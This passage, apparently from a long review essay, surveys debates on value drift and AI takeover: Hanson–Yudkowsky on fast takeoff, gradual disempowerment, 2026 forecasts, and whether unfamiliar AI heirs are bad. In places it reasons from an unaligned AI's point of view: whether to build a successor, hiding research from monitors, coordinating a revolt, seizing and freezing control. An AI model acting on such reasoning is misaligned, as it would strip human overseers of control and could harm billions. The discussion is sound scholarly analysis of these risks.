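But this kind of selection would keep human values only where they helped a culture survive, and Bostrom's tireless workers would be very well adapted. Hanson's proposal might therefore correct drift as he defines it while moving values further from ours than drift would have.

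### Core values and moral learning

Some of Hanson's critics think that basic human values have hardly changed. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that people change their minds about means, while core values such as wanting to experience happiness stay much the same. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people seldom know which of their goals are basic, such as whether they want money in order to be liked or the reverse.

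Hanson also argued that the answer depends on how abstractly one describes a value. A man who loves a certain song may not mind if people forget it, as long as they still listen to hip hop. He may not mind losing hip hop if there is still music, or even losing music if people still enjoy something difficult and skilful. Hanson could find no principle for where to stop. The share of values that have changed can therefore range from almost none, if the descriptions are vague enough, to almost all if they are specific enough. This means Grace's claim can be tested only if someone says what belongs to the core before looking at the history. She replied that people have reason to preserve whatever they do value, even if they can't say exactly what it is.

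In another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, once over the shock, would approve of much in the modern world and on reflection would endorse most of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson listed things that would still offend such a visitor, such as our neglect of the gods, of elders and of family lineage. Mowshowitz answered that much ancient worship was offered in exchange for benefits. A Greek who honoured Apollo for that reason would stop if he learned that it brought none, and his values need not have changed. Hanson doubted that most people had held their views on family, war or death for practical reasons. He also thought that people mostly go along with the world around them and that arguments seldom change their values.

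If Mowshowitz is right about slavery, some of what looks like drift is moral learning. Learning would also pull societies toward a centre, but the centre would be the correct view instead of human nature. Societies should then reach the same conclusions as they learn more, and rarely go back. Slavery fits fairly well, since nearly every society once allowed it, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it in law. Other cases fit badly. German Jews gained full legal equality in 1871 and lost it again under the Nazis. On divorce and homosexuality, countries have moved further apart while information has spread more easily than ever, although a believer in progress could say some countries are just ahead of others.

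The feeling that values have improved is poor evidence that they have. In a random walk, older positions are typically further from today's. So even if values drifted at random, each generation looking back would tend to see its ancestors' views moving steadily closer to its own. The essayist Gwern adds in *Narrowing circle* that standards of evidence and ideas about what exists have changed along with ethics, so there may be no neutral standard for comparing two ages.

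Imagining what people would endorse after reflection does not entirely solve this. Values depend on more than information, and the same person may reach different conclusions when rich or poor, angry or calm. An ancient Greek who lived among us long enough to understand our world would also absorb its habits. If he then approved of our values, that might show that they were right, or only that he had adopted them.

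### Deciding now or leaving it to a successor

A generation that faces an irreversible decision has to weigh what its successors will learn against the risk that their values will have drifted from its own. Economists can model this by letting each generation either decide or pass the choice on. In such a model, a generation's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it would have chosen with full information.

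Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Each generation of waiting removes 10 units of expected loss by reducing ignorance. Values also move one unit per generation, always in the same direction, so a decision *n* generations from now costs the first generation *n*<sup>2</sup> units in disagreement. Its net gain from waiting is

10*n* − *n*<sup>2</sup>

This peaks at 25 at five generations. It falls to zero at ten, and after that the first generation would have done better to decide for itself.

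But the fifth generation will do the same calculation from its own values and will want to wait another five generations. If the first generation expects its successors to keep postponing the decision until long after the tenth, it will decide at once and give up a gain that it and its successors could have shared. A planner who cared equally about every generation would often wait longer. A government could in theory pay early generations to wait and tax the later ones who benefit, but that would usually mean borrowing money and relying on descendants to repay it.

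The result changes if values take a random walk. With a typical step of one unit, the expected squared distance grows by only one unit per generation, so the first generation gains 9 units from each generation of waiting while there is still something to learn. If values are also pulled back toward a centre, the loss from disagreement eventually stops growing. Steady movement in one direction, as in Western answers to the World Values Survey, is therefore a stronger reason to decide early than random movement of the same size.

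In another version, all generations want the same thing on average, but each temporarily differs from that average in some way. A generation with ordinary preferences can leave an irreversible choice to its successors, who will probably agree with it, but one with very unusual preferences expects its successors to undo its plans, so it makes the choice while it can. The generation that decides is therefore likely to have values far from those of the generations before and after it.

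## How slow divergence differs from a fast AI takeoff

The forecasts of drift described so far involve many agents over many generations. In the best-known worry about AI, a single machine becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks or months, then uses that power however it likes. Both forecasts end with powerful agents that don't want what we want, so people easily confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other.

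### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a fast AI takeoff for several weeks on the blog they then shared. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that he expected an AI to eventually become good enough at AI research to make strong improvements to itself. Each improvement would help it find the next, and its abilities would rise sharply until its hardware limited them. He thought this rise might take a week, but said his argument would still hold if it took two years.

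Yudkowsky gave an unusual reason for expecting a fast takeoff. A 2-gigahertz processor can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations in a row in a week and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He saw no reason why the number of operations an AI needed should fall inside that fairly narrow range, so he expected its growth to be either far too slow for people to notice or far too fast for them to follow. But people will do most of the early research, so the process will start at a human pace. It may stay near that pace for as long as the AI needs people to build its chips and run its experiments.

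Whether growth explodes depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Let *y* be the AI's ability, and suppose it grows at the rate

d*y*/d*t* = *k* × *y*<sup>*p*</sup>

If *p* is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, like savings that earn compound interest. If *p* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. An AI whose first doubling took a year would, on paper, complete all its later doublings within another two and a half years. If *p* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, so if the first took a year, the tenth would take almost 23.

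Yudkowsky thought an AI that tried to improve itself would probably either stall or improve explosively. Hanson answered that real growth depends on dozens of factors that improve together, many with diminishing returns, and that these usually produce steady exponential growth overall.

Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. If tools that improve one another could carry a small group far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's group had an excellent chance. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that building good tools takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

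Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the human brain, which is similar in design to a chimpanzee's and only about four times the size, but far more powerful. He took this as a sign that modest changes to a mind can bring enormous gains. He added that Engelbart's tools didn't change his engineers' brains, while an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements. Hanson replied that we can know a design has flaws without knowing how hard they are to fix.

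Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what Yudkowsky was predicting. Hanson took him to mean that an AI could go from insignificance to world domination in about a week. Hanson estimated that this would require about sixty doublings, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky said that was too fast. He expected that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, that the AI would then grow between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it mastered nanotechnology, and that it would keep growing after that.

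In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI's goals go wrong only in the short period before it learns to preserve them. Researchers with a shallow understanding of their AI fail to give it the goals they intend. The AI then rewrites itself haphazardly, which may shift its goals further. Once it can guarantee that its changes preserve its goals, those goals freeze forever, and nobody gets a chance to repair them.

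Hanson expected values to keep changing as culture and technology accumulated. When Yudkowsky asked for an example, Hanson suggested emulated people who were only mildly upset at dying because many recent copies of them would live on. He thought some people from our time might survive at the margins of such a world. He expected that future minds would probably enforce modest claims to land or sunlight to keep the peace among themselves, and that these claims would be plenty to live on in such a rich world. But they would not enforce a legal system that gave most income to a few ancients.

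Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily agree to exclude humans from the legal system. This part of the dispute has little to do with speed, since humans could lose their property in either a slow or a fast transition.

In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a narrower question in person. According to Hanson's *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, they argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. The question was about control rather than growth, so Hanson would have been right even if AI transformed the world within a year, as long as power remained spread among many owners.

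### Hanson's 2023 argument

By 2023, ChatGPT had alarmed many people, and some were calling for a pause in AI development until researchers could guarantee that AIs would always do what humans wanted. Hanson answered that our descendants would never meet that standard, with or without AI.

He started from three premises. Anthropologists have shown that human culture is very plastic. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change. And past trends and theory both suggest that technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster within about a century. He concluded that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour from ours, and so will be unaligned.

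If change came fifty times faster, an economy that now doubles every twenty years would double about every five months. Someone who lived another sixty years would see as much change as 3,000 years would bring at today's rate. Hanson pointed out that people might then still be alive when their unaligned descendants arrived, and might come into conflict with them as the weaker side.

The premises support divergence better than they support a thousand years' worth of it in twenty years. A thousand years normally spans about forty human generations, while twenty years is less than one. Kiley and Vaisey's surveys suggest that adults' attitudes seldom change for good, so much of a society's change has to wait for new people to replace old ones. Human values could hardly change that fast unless adults became far more changeable than they are now.

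Minds that people can copy or train in days could change that fast, but then the argument no longer excludes AI. It is also hard to see what besides machine labour would make the economy grow fifty times faster. Without such machines, Hanson's first two premises still suggest divergence, but over centuries.

Hanson thought the default future of slow divergence was close to the takeoff scenario and listed three main differences. In a takeoff, our descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, but he doubted this could matter so much. The change also happens much faster, which he found implausible. Finally, a single AI grows instead of the whole world, so obsolete humans are less likely to keep their property.

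In the slower future, older minds might hope to retire and live off their investments. Hanson warned that even this was far from assured if culture changed as much in a decade as it would in a thousand years at current rates. That pace would be a hundred times today's and twice the minimum in his premise.

Hanson's list leaves out that the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario fixes its goals after taking over, and so controls the future permanently. In Hanson's default future, the agents who replace us will in turn lose control to descendants with other values.

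Hanson put the probability of a takeoff at "much less than one percent" in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He argued that the scenario requires too many unlikely things at once. An AI must find a far faster way to improve itself, the method must work across a very wide range of tasks, and one project must keep it to itself. The AI must also act as an agent with its own goals, those goals must change radically as it grows, and its owners must fail to notice despite testing and monitoring it.

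If each of these six conditions had an independent 40% chance (an invented figure), all six would hold about 0.4% of the time. But readers of the essay pointed out that the goals need not change, since they may be wrong from the start. Companies also now sell AI agents widely, so that condition is no longer speculative. Dropping these two conditions raises the figure to about 2.6%, so the estimate depends heavily on which conditions a takeoff needs. The remaining conditions are probably not independent either, because an AI that was very good at research might also be good at hiding what it had found.

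| | Fast takeoff | Slow divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | From about a week to a few years | Centuries at today's pace, perhaps decades if growth speeds up fiftyfold |
| Number of agents | One AI, perhaps with many copies | Many lineages that compete, trade and mix |
| Source of the mismatch | Developers miss their target, and haphazard self-modification may add to the error | Changes of mind, imperfect inheritance and selection over many handovers |
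| Do goals keep moving afterwards? | No, the AI freezes them | Yes, unless something stops the drift |
| Older minds and their property | The AI takes everything unless its goals protect them | They may live on savings for as long as the law holds, with a shrinking share of wealth |
| Evidence that would count against it | Rivals stay close behind the leader, self-improvement brings diminishing returns, or developers reliably instil the goals they intend | Values stay put through many generations of rapid change, or agents learn to pass on their goals without error |

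### Whether AIs would differ from us more than future humans would

If AIs and future humans were equally likely to reject our values, it would make little sense to fear only the AIs. Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of unfair partiality. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies partly with a factual argument.

Hanson expects people to design AIs to fill human roles, so that they think and act roughly like humans, and he expects the law to restrain them as it restrains us. Carlsmith finds this under-argued. An AI that fits into the economy doesn't necessarily share our values, just as an employee may do excellent work for a company without caring about its aims. And laws that protect humans may stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power.

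Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how much our values would horrify ancient Greeks who had time to reflect. If Carlsmith is right on both points, human descendants may stay closer to us than Hanson thinks, and AIs may end up further away.

Inborn appetites and emotions help keep human culture from drifting too far. An AI has no such restraint unless its training supplies one, so its values could end up much further from where they began, even if they changed in random steps of the same size as human values.

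In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that people can predict little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is powerful. Evolution, for example, gave humans a taste for sweet food, which was a good source of energy, but humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. An AI might likewise satisfy its trained desires in ways its makers would never choose.

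Hanson replied in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that this argument would apply to any descendants changed by training or selection. By its logic, we should expect human descendants to kill us too, because we can't predict what they will want and they will be stronger than us. He suspected that past training does tell us something, and that not all influence has to come at the start. People might spend a long time watching how AIs behave and rewarding the behaviour they like.

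A commenter replied that random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, but changes by a knowledgeable designer need not. Similarly, people who love fun could deliberately make others who love it too. This answers the claim that any change would be fatal, but it applies to human descendants only if someone is steering how their values change, and Hanson argues that nobody is.

Another reader, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, argued that AIs may not form a single side. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. An AI planning a revolt would also have to tell other AIs, any of which might report it. Someone replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned. Without such AIs, the result might look much the same to us whether or not they cooperate, just as rival armies can destroy a village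 without agreeing to do so.

### Would an AI build a successor it could not align?

Omohundro's argument that agents guard their goals suggests that an AI might have reason to slow a takeoff. Suppose an AI has goals its developers never intended and could design a much more capable successor. Since humans failed to align the first AI, it may also fail to align its successor, and would then lose control of the future to it. A cautious AI might therefore wait until it knew how to pass on its goals, or not build a successor at all.

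The strength of this argument depends on how well the AI expects to do without a successor. Suppose it thinks its developers will soon replace it, and gives itself a 1% chance of getting what it wants before then. A successor would have a 50% chance of achieving its own aims and a 10% chance of sharing the first AI's aims. Building the successor would raise the first AI's chance of success from 1% to 5%, so the first AI should go ahead. If it already controlled the world and expected a 90% chance of success, building the same successor would cut that chance to 5%, so it should refuse.

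An AI has little to lose during a race, so its reluctance is weakest then and strongest after one agent has won. This reluctance may do less to prevent a takeoff than to make the winner conservative afterwards, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that the winner's goals would stop changing.

An AI can become much more powerful without designing a new mind. It can run more copies of itself, buy faster chips or write better tools, and its goals may stay the same. Today, a company usually decides whether to build a new model. An AI that writes one part of a training program at a time may never face a clear choice about whether to build its replacement, and if it refuses, the company can use another model. An AI may also overestimate its ability to control its successor, as its own makers did, or not care what happens after its present task.

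Competition further limits how much a takeoff would be slowed by AIs' reluctance to build successors that might not share their goals. If one AI holds back and another doesn't, the careless one gets the more capable successor, just as a careless lineage might overtake Shulman's careful colonists. But the same reluctance could make AIs useful allies to people who want to slow AI development, since both would gain from a reliable way of passing on goals.

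### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future that falls between a sudden takeover and slow drift. Humans lose control of their civilization fairly quickly, but no AI seizes power, and the loss doesn't require AIs to coordinate a takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why economies, cultures and states serve human needs at all. People steer these systems openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think people have a stronger, less visible influence because the systems cannot run without them. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies have to pay workers because they need them, and workers then spend the money on things they want.

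If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, wages stop supporting consumer demand. Companies that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't. A government has less reason to please its citizens if it is funded by taxes on AI companies, and less reason to fear them if its police and soldiers are automated. AI companies can also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their position.

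Culture changes in a similar way. Ideas have always depended on people, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually limited its own spread. Once AIs can create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful ideology could spread without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

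Humans may lose influence in relative or absolute terms. In the relative version, people grow richer while AIs control a rising share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America. Some of these cultures now produce more elaborate art and reach a wider public than ever, but have little power in the countries around them. In the absolute version, AIs outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

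Gradual disempowerment differs from value drift because nobody's goals have to change. Every human could keep the same values, and every AI could do exactly what its owner asked, while competition among owners led to outcomes none of them wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Value drift could follow, since humans without influence can't correct the values of the agents that have it.

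One possible gap in the argument is that people who owned the machines could live on profits instead of wages, as Christiano's model of machine heirs suggests. But many people own no shares, and those who do would depend on a government continuing to enforce their claims.

Oil states are a partial test of whether citizens keep political power when their government depends less on their taxes. Saudi Arabia's rulers can fund much of their budget without taxing their citizens' income, and they give those citizens little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government needs less tax money from its citizens, but Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army.

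### Takeoff forecasts in late 2026

Hanson expected emulated human brains to arrive before other human-level AI, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says this probably makes Hanson's side of the 2008 debate less relevant, and that Christiano took over as the main defender of a gradual takeoff with his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds".

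By November 2026, Christiano expected very rapid progress. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano predicted AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also shortened its timelines that month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

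Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By those estimates, AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7, so a year's work takes about seven months. The estimate covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether other labs have sped up as much.

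The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. The group became known for a scenario set in 2027, but its December 2025 model pointed to automated coders in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to the Japanese editor Isshiki (一色) in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, less than three months before the sharp change in November. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and warns against plans that fail if the date is earlier or later than expected.

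None of these forecasts settles the question from 2011. A superhuman researcher at one company could put it far ahead of the rest, or several companies could reach the same point within months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already compete closely, which is some evidence against a single winner. Their rivalry protects people less if all of their AIs have goals nobody intended.

### Why faster progress brings the long run closer

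In 2017 Hanson pointed out that a takeoff requires one small team and its AI to become better at innovation or theft than everyone else combined, including other AI teams. Very smart machines and much faster innovation worldwide are not enough on their own. If all the labs sped up equally, the world could therefore grow enormously without a takeoff.

The same acceleration would still matter for slow divergence, because drift depends on the number of handovers. An AI lineage that produced a successor every day instead of every week would go through 500 handovers in about sixteen months instead of almost ten years. If each handover were equally risky at either pace, the chance of losing the original goals would be the same, but people would have far less time to notice the problem.

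Faster progress does not always mean more handovers, though. A lab might make the same progress with a few large redesigns, which would leave fewer chances for error but make each possible error larger. AIs that do alignment research could also make each handover safer. If they cut the risk per handover from 1% to 0.001%, a lineage's chance of keeping its goals through 500 handovers would rise from under 1% to about 99.5%.

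In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Hanson said he was not sure why clock time should matter, rather than the rate at which the creatures involved experience events. Clock time may not matter for a society of fast digital minds, but humans will still vote, sue and raise children at their old speed. If change came fifty times faster than it does now, a government elected for four years would face as much change as now happens in two centuries, and most of its laws would be out of date before the next election.

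A fast takeoff would stop values from drifting if Yudkowsky is right that the winning AI would freeze its own. That AI could also prevent other lineages from competing with it, so the long succession of descendants that Hanson expects, each with values that would surprise the last, would never begin.

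## Whether it is bad for descendants to want something else

A forecast that descendants will want something else doesn't settle whether that is bad, and even if it is bad, their creators may not be entitled to prevent it. A father might foresee that his grown daughter will leave the family religion, think it a great loss, and still believe he has no right to stop her. Hanson expects very different descendants and would mostly let them be. Yudkowsky expects AIs with very different values and thinks they would destroy nearly everything worthwhile. C. S. Lewis worried more about creators who succeed in controlling their descendants than about descendants who go astray.

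### Lewis on the power to choose what people value

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is really a power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. The owner of an aeroplane decides who may fly in it, and the people beneath a bomber have no say in how it is used. People who use contraception for selective breeding exercise this power over people who are not yet born.

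Lewis complained that writers on society, unlike physicists, forget to include time among the dimensions. Each generation has some power over later ones and frees itself from some of the power of earlier ones, so human power does not simply build up. If one generation, perhaps in the thirtieth century, learned to give its descendants any character it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be weaker than that generation. However wonderful their machines, their ancestors would already have decided how they would use them. Even within that generation, a few hundred people would decide for billions.

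Teachers have always tried to mould children, but Lewis thought two things had limited them. Their schemes mostly failed because real mothers, nurses and children were too stubborn to follow them. Teachers also believed that the morality they taught applied to them too. Lewis called this morality the Tao and thought the great traditions shared its principles. Lewis's future "Conditioners" would have methods that worked and would treat conscience as one more product to design.

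The Conditioners would have to choose which conscience to produce. Lewis argued that they could not consult their sense of duty or their concern for posterity, because they would be deciding whether anyone should go on having either. They could act only on their impulses, which would depend on heredity, digestion and the weather. Just when humans seemed to have conquered nature, a few people would rule everyone else according to their own natural impulses.

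Lewis's claim about motives is doubtful, because people don't usually lose a feeling when they learn where it came from. A mother who learns that her love for her child evolved still loves the child. A planner who can explain his hatred of cruelty can still act on it, just as Omohundro's book-loving agent judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. Lewis would answer that this planner is inconsistent, since he obeys a morality he calls a mere product. But an inconsistent planner may still be kind, and Lewis admitted that some of the Conditioners' impulses might be benevolent, though he doubted they would have much influence.

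Lewis's claim about power is stronger, but it assumes that the moulding lasts. If people in the fortieth century could rewrite the values they had been given by people in the thirtieth, the earlier generation would have no special mastery over them. A generation also does not free its descendants by refusing to choose their values. Markets, chance and whichever ideas spread fastest would shape those values instead, and the descendants would have no more say in them. Lewis therefore gives a good reason to worry about only a few people making the choice, but a weaker reason to hope that nobody makes it.

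Lewis thought morality should be able to change. He contrasted a theorist who reforms a language's spelling for commercial convenience with a great poet who changes the language in its own spirit. A moral reformer, he thought, should show that a rule conflicts with something its defenders consider more fundamental. The abolition of slavery might pass this test, but a sudden indifference to cruelty would not. The test is harder to apply over thousands of handovers, because each small change may look like a reform from within to whoever makes it, even if the founders would have rejected the combined result.

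### Whether it is unfair to prefer human heirs

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson built on Moravec's idea of machines as humanity's children to argue against fearing AI. He wrote that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", not rival aliens, and that fighting them because they are strange is therefore an evolutionary mistake.

He uses the word "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of a person and her descendants. For billions of years this was mostly DNA, but he argues that in humans it has mostly been culture for at least the last ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs human traits such as laughter, friendship and curiosity, and AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass these on, so AIs will carry our genes in his broad sense. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even those very different from themselves.

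Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because space settlers might one day outnumber, and perhaps kill, those who stayed. He argues that evolution gives people no general reason to prefer one kind of descendant to another before both exist, though it may make sense to take sides once they do. He therefore wants people to leave AIs free to adapt and choose what they become, and describes complete alignment as enslavement or mind control.

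He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to do badly in space. With AI, this exception may cover almost everyone, because most people alive today might have no heirs, in any sense they care about, in a world of machines. A handful of companies build the leading AIs, so AI is less like emigration than like a single family from another country becoming the ancestors of everybody on Earth, which few people would find comforting. An AI does inherit something from each of the millions of people whose writing it learned from, but very little from any one of them, and a company decides which parts to strengthen.

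The appeal to natural selection is also weaker than it seems. If some birds raised chicks from anywhere in their species instead of their own, the habit wouldn't spread, because those chicks would be no more likely than any others to inherit it. Similarly, selection would favour care for AIs only if the AIs passed on the tendency to care. In any case, selection would favour men who donate constantly to sperm banks, but hardly anyone thinks it is wrong not to, so what selection favours is a poor guide to what is right.

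Carlsmith reconstructs the charge of partiality from the claim that people fear AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and to create a future with almost no value. If both expectations are false, the argument goes, only favouritism can explain the extra fear. Carlsmith replies that the people most worried about AI generally don't object to silicon minds and are happy to care about AIs' welfare. He adds that liberal tolerance has never required people to overlook a difference such as a wish to kill their children. Whether the charge is fair therefore depends on what AIs will be like.

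Whether the descendants experience anything could matter a great deal. If AIs keep telling jokes but nobody finds anything funny, laughter has survived only as behaviour, much as in Bostrom's society of outsourcers.

But conscious heirs could make poor use of the universe. In a 2018 post, Christiano distinguished whether an AI deserves our concern from whether we should be happy to see it in charge. An AI might suffer terribly from mistreatment and still fill the galaxies with something pointless. He wrote that people tend to compare AIs to children but could just as well imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space to maximize its profits. He also warned that people will be able to build AIs that look sympathetic whether or not they deserve sympathy.

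Barnett is more hopeful in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He thinks that even AIs with preferences unlike ours will probably be conscious, and that training on human data will give them most of our social and moral concepts. He would bring them into the legal system and let them control part of the future, as people do with their children. AIs could share our concepts without caring about them, just as a con man can understand honesty without valuing it. Still, under Barnett's proposal, the people already here could keep control of the rest of the future.

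Children normally inherit from their parents peacefully, but an AI takeover could be violent. In a comment reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Even someone who thought AIs had better values than ours would have a strong reason to oppose such a takeover. Conversely, heirs could take over peacefully, with everyone's consent, and then create a future that none of those people would have wanted.

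### If small differences matter, whom can anyone trust?

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith argues that a common reason for distrusting AIs also applies to humans. He uses "deep atheism" to mean a basic lack of trust that either nature or intelligence will produce good results unaided.

The reason comes from Yudkowsky's view that value is fragile. If a very powerful agent had all our values except our dislike of boredom, it might spend eternity replaying one perfect experience. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary cases and disagree completely about extreme ones. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for several stops, then end in different cities. Under nearly every theory, people should give to charity and not rob the poor. But following one theory to its extreme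 might mean filling the universe with pleasure, while following another might mean filling it with hymns.

How fragile value is depends on how its parts combine. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, *x* and *y*, and that neither is worth anything to us without the other. If the value of the result is

√(*x* × *y*)

the best division is 50 units of each, for a value of 50. An agent that cares slightly too much about *x* and divides them 60 to 40 still achieves 49. An agent that ignores *y* achieves nothing. But if the value is √*x* + √*y*, so that one good can partly make up for the lack of the other, even the agent that ignores *y* achieves 71% of the maximum. Katja Grace has similarly pointed out, as Carlsmith notes, that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific kinds of small difference.

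Carlsmith asks why the argument, if it works, should condemn only AIs. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best possible experience, or with happy lives inside a simulation. If they still felt that way after careful reflection, they would, by Yudkowsky's standards, be as dangerous as a paperclip maximizer. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care mainly about reducing suffering, but with unlimited power the former might fill the universe with bliss and the latter might empty it of life.

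The same worry applies to a person's own future self. After she reads a book or falls in love, her values may never be quite the same. If every small difference in values is disastrous, she can trust only her present self, and she would have to take control of the universe before she changed. Carlsmith does not believe this, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. But he considers some of the abstract assumptions behind Yudkowsky's case about AI open to question, and he thinks they lead toward this conclusion unless something else blocks it.

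Anyone who accepted the conclusion would have to fear human descendants as well as AIs. Hanson would then be right that the two cases are alike, but this would not justify his tolerance, because a person could respond by trying to control both. Aligning AI with "humanity" would not help much, since there would be no single human standard to align it with. Everybody would also have a reason to seize power first, but trying to do so would be a bad strategy even for people who accepted the conclusion. Among a thousand equally strong contenders, each would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting everything. Each would do at least as well on average from any settlement that gave it a thousandth of what it wanted.

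Carlsmith resists the conclusion partly because he doubts that value is so fragile. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. He is less willing to assume that everyone would agree after enough reflection, which he considers a convenient hypothesis that still needs defending.

His main answer is that the problem comes from imagining anyone as dictator of the universe. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because laws, incentives and a rough balance of power keep any one of them from gaining absolute power. We might therefore worry less about what our descendants value and more about how power is distributed among them.

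But a balance of power isn't enough by itself. A world of rival AIs that want only staples or thumbtacks would have no dictator, but it would contain hardly anything good. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, though not total control. In a 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", he examined whether good values have built-in disadvantages in competition, a question on which Bostrom and Shulman disagree.

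A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that not every powerful newcomer with different values makes us worse off. If every one did, ordinary population growth would harm everyone already alive. A person has ten times as much relative power in a world of 800 million people as in a world of eight billion, but the reader doubted that he would be better off in the smaller world. This is a good reason not to treat AIs as a threat merely because they want other things. But the argument depends on the newcomers having something to gain from trade with us, and the reader made an exception for AIs that were warlike or united against humans.

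### What a future run by strangers might be worth

Soares points out in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that a person who welcomes unfamiliar heirs is acting on a value the heirs may not have. A tolerant civilization might free an AI that then allows nothing unlike itself to exist. Christiano accepts this narrow claim but disputes how likely AIs are to care so little about humans that they kill everyone.

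Christiano's own 2018 thought experiment leads to a similar problem. Suppose a civilization that can't align its AI instead simulates a planet until intelligent life evolves there, then hands its world over to the simulated creatures. If every civilization did this, each would give up one world and receive another. But intolerant civilizations would keep their own worlds and also accept those of tolerant ones, so tolerance would become rarer with each swap. Christiano's remedy is to test the creatures first and hand over power only to those that would do the same for others. But predicting what an unfamiliar civilization will do once it has power may be about as hard as aligning an AI.

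Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather put it in charge than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has no value, a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover about a quarter of the value that people would lose by failing at alignment, but said that more thought could move this figure to zero or to above 90%.

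The LessWrong forum essay *Will Values and Competition Decouple?* gives a lower estimate. Its author thinks there is more than a 30% chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely. If it does, the AIs that end up in control would be rather like an alien species, and the author estimates that a future they control would be worth, on average, 10% as much as one humans control.

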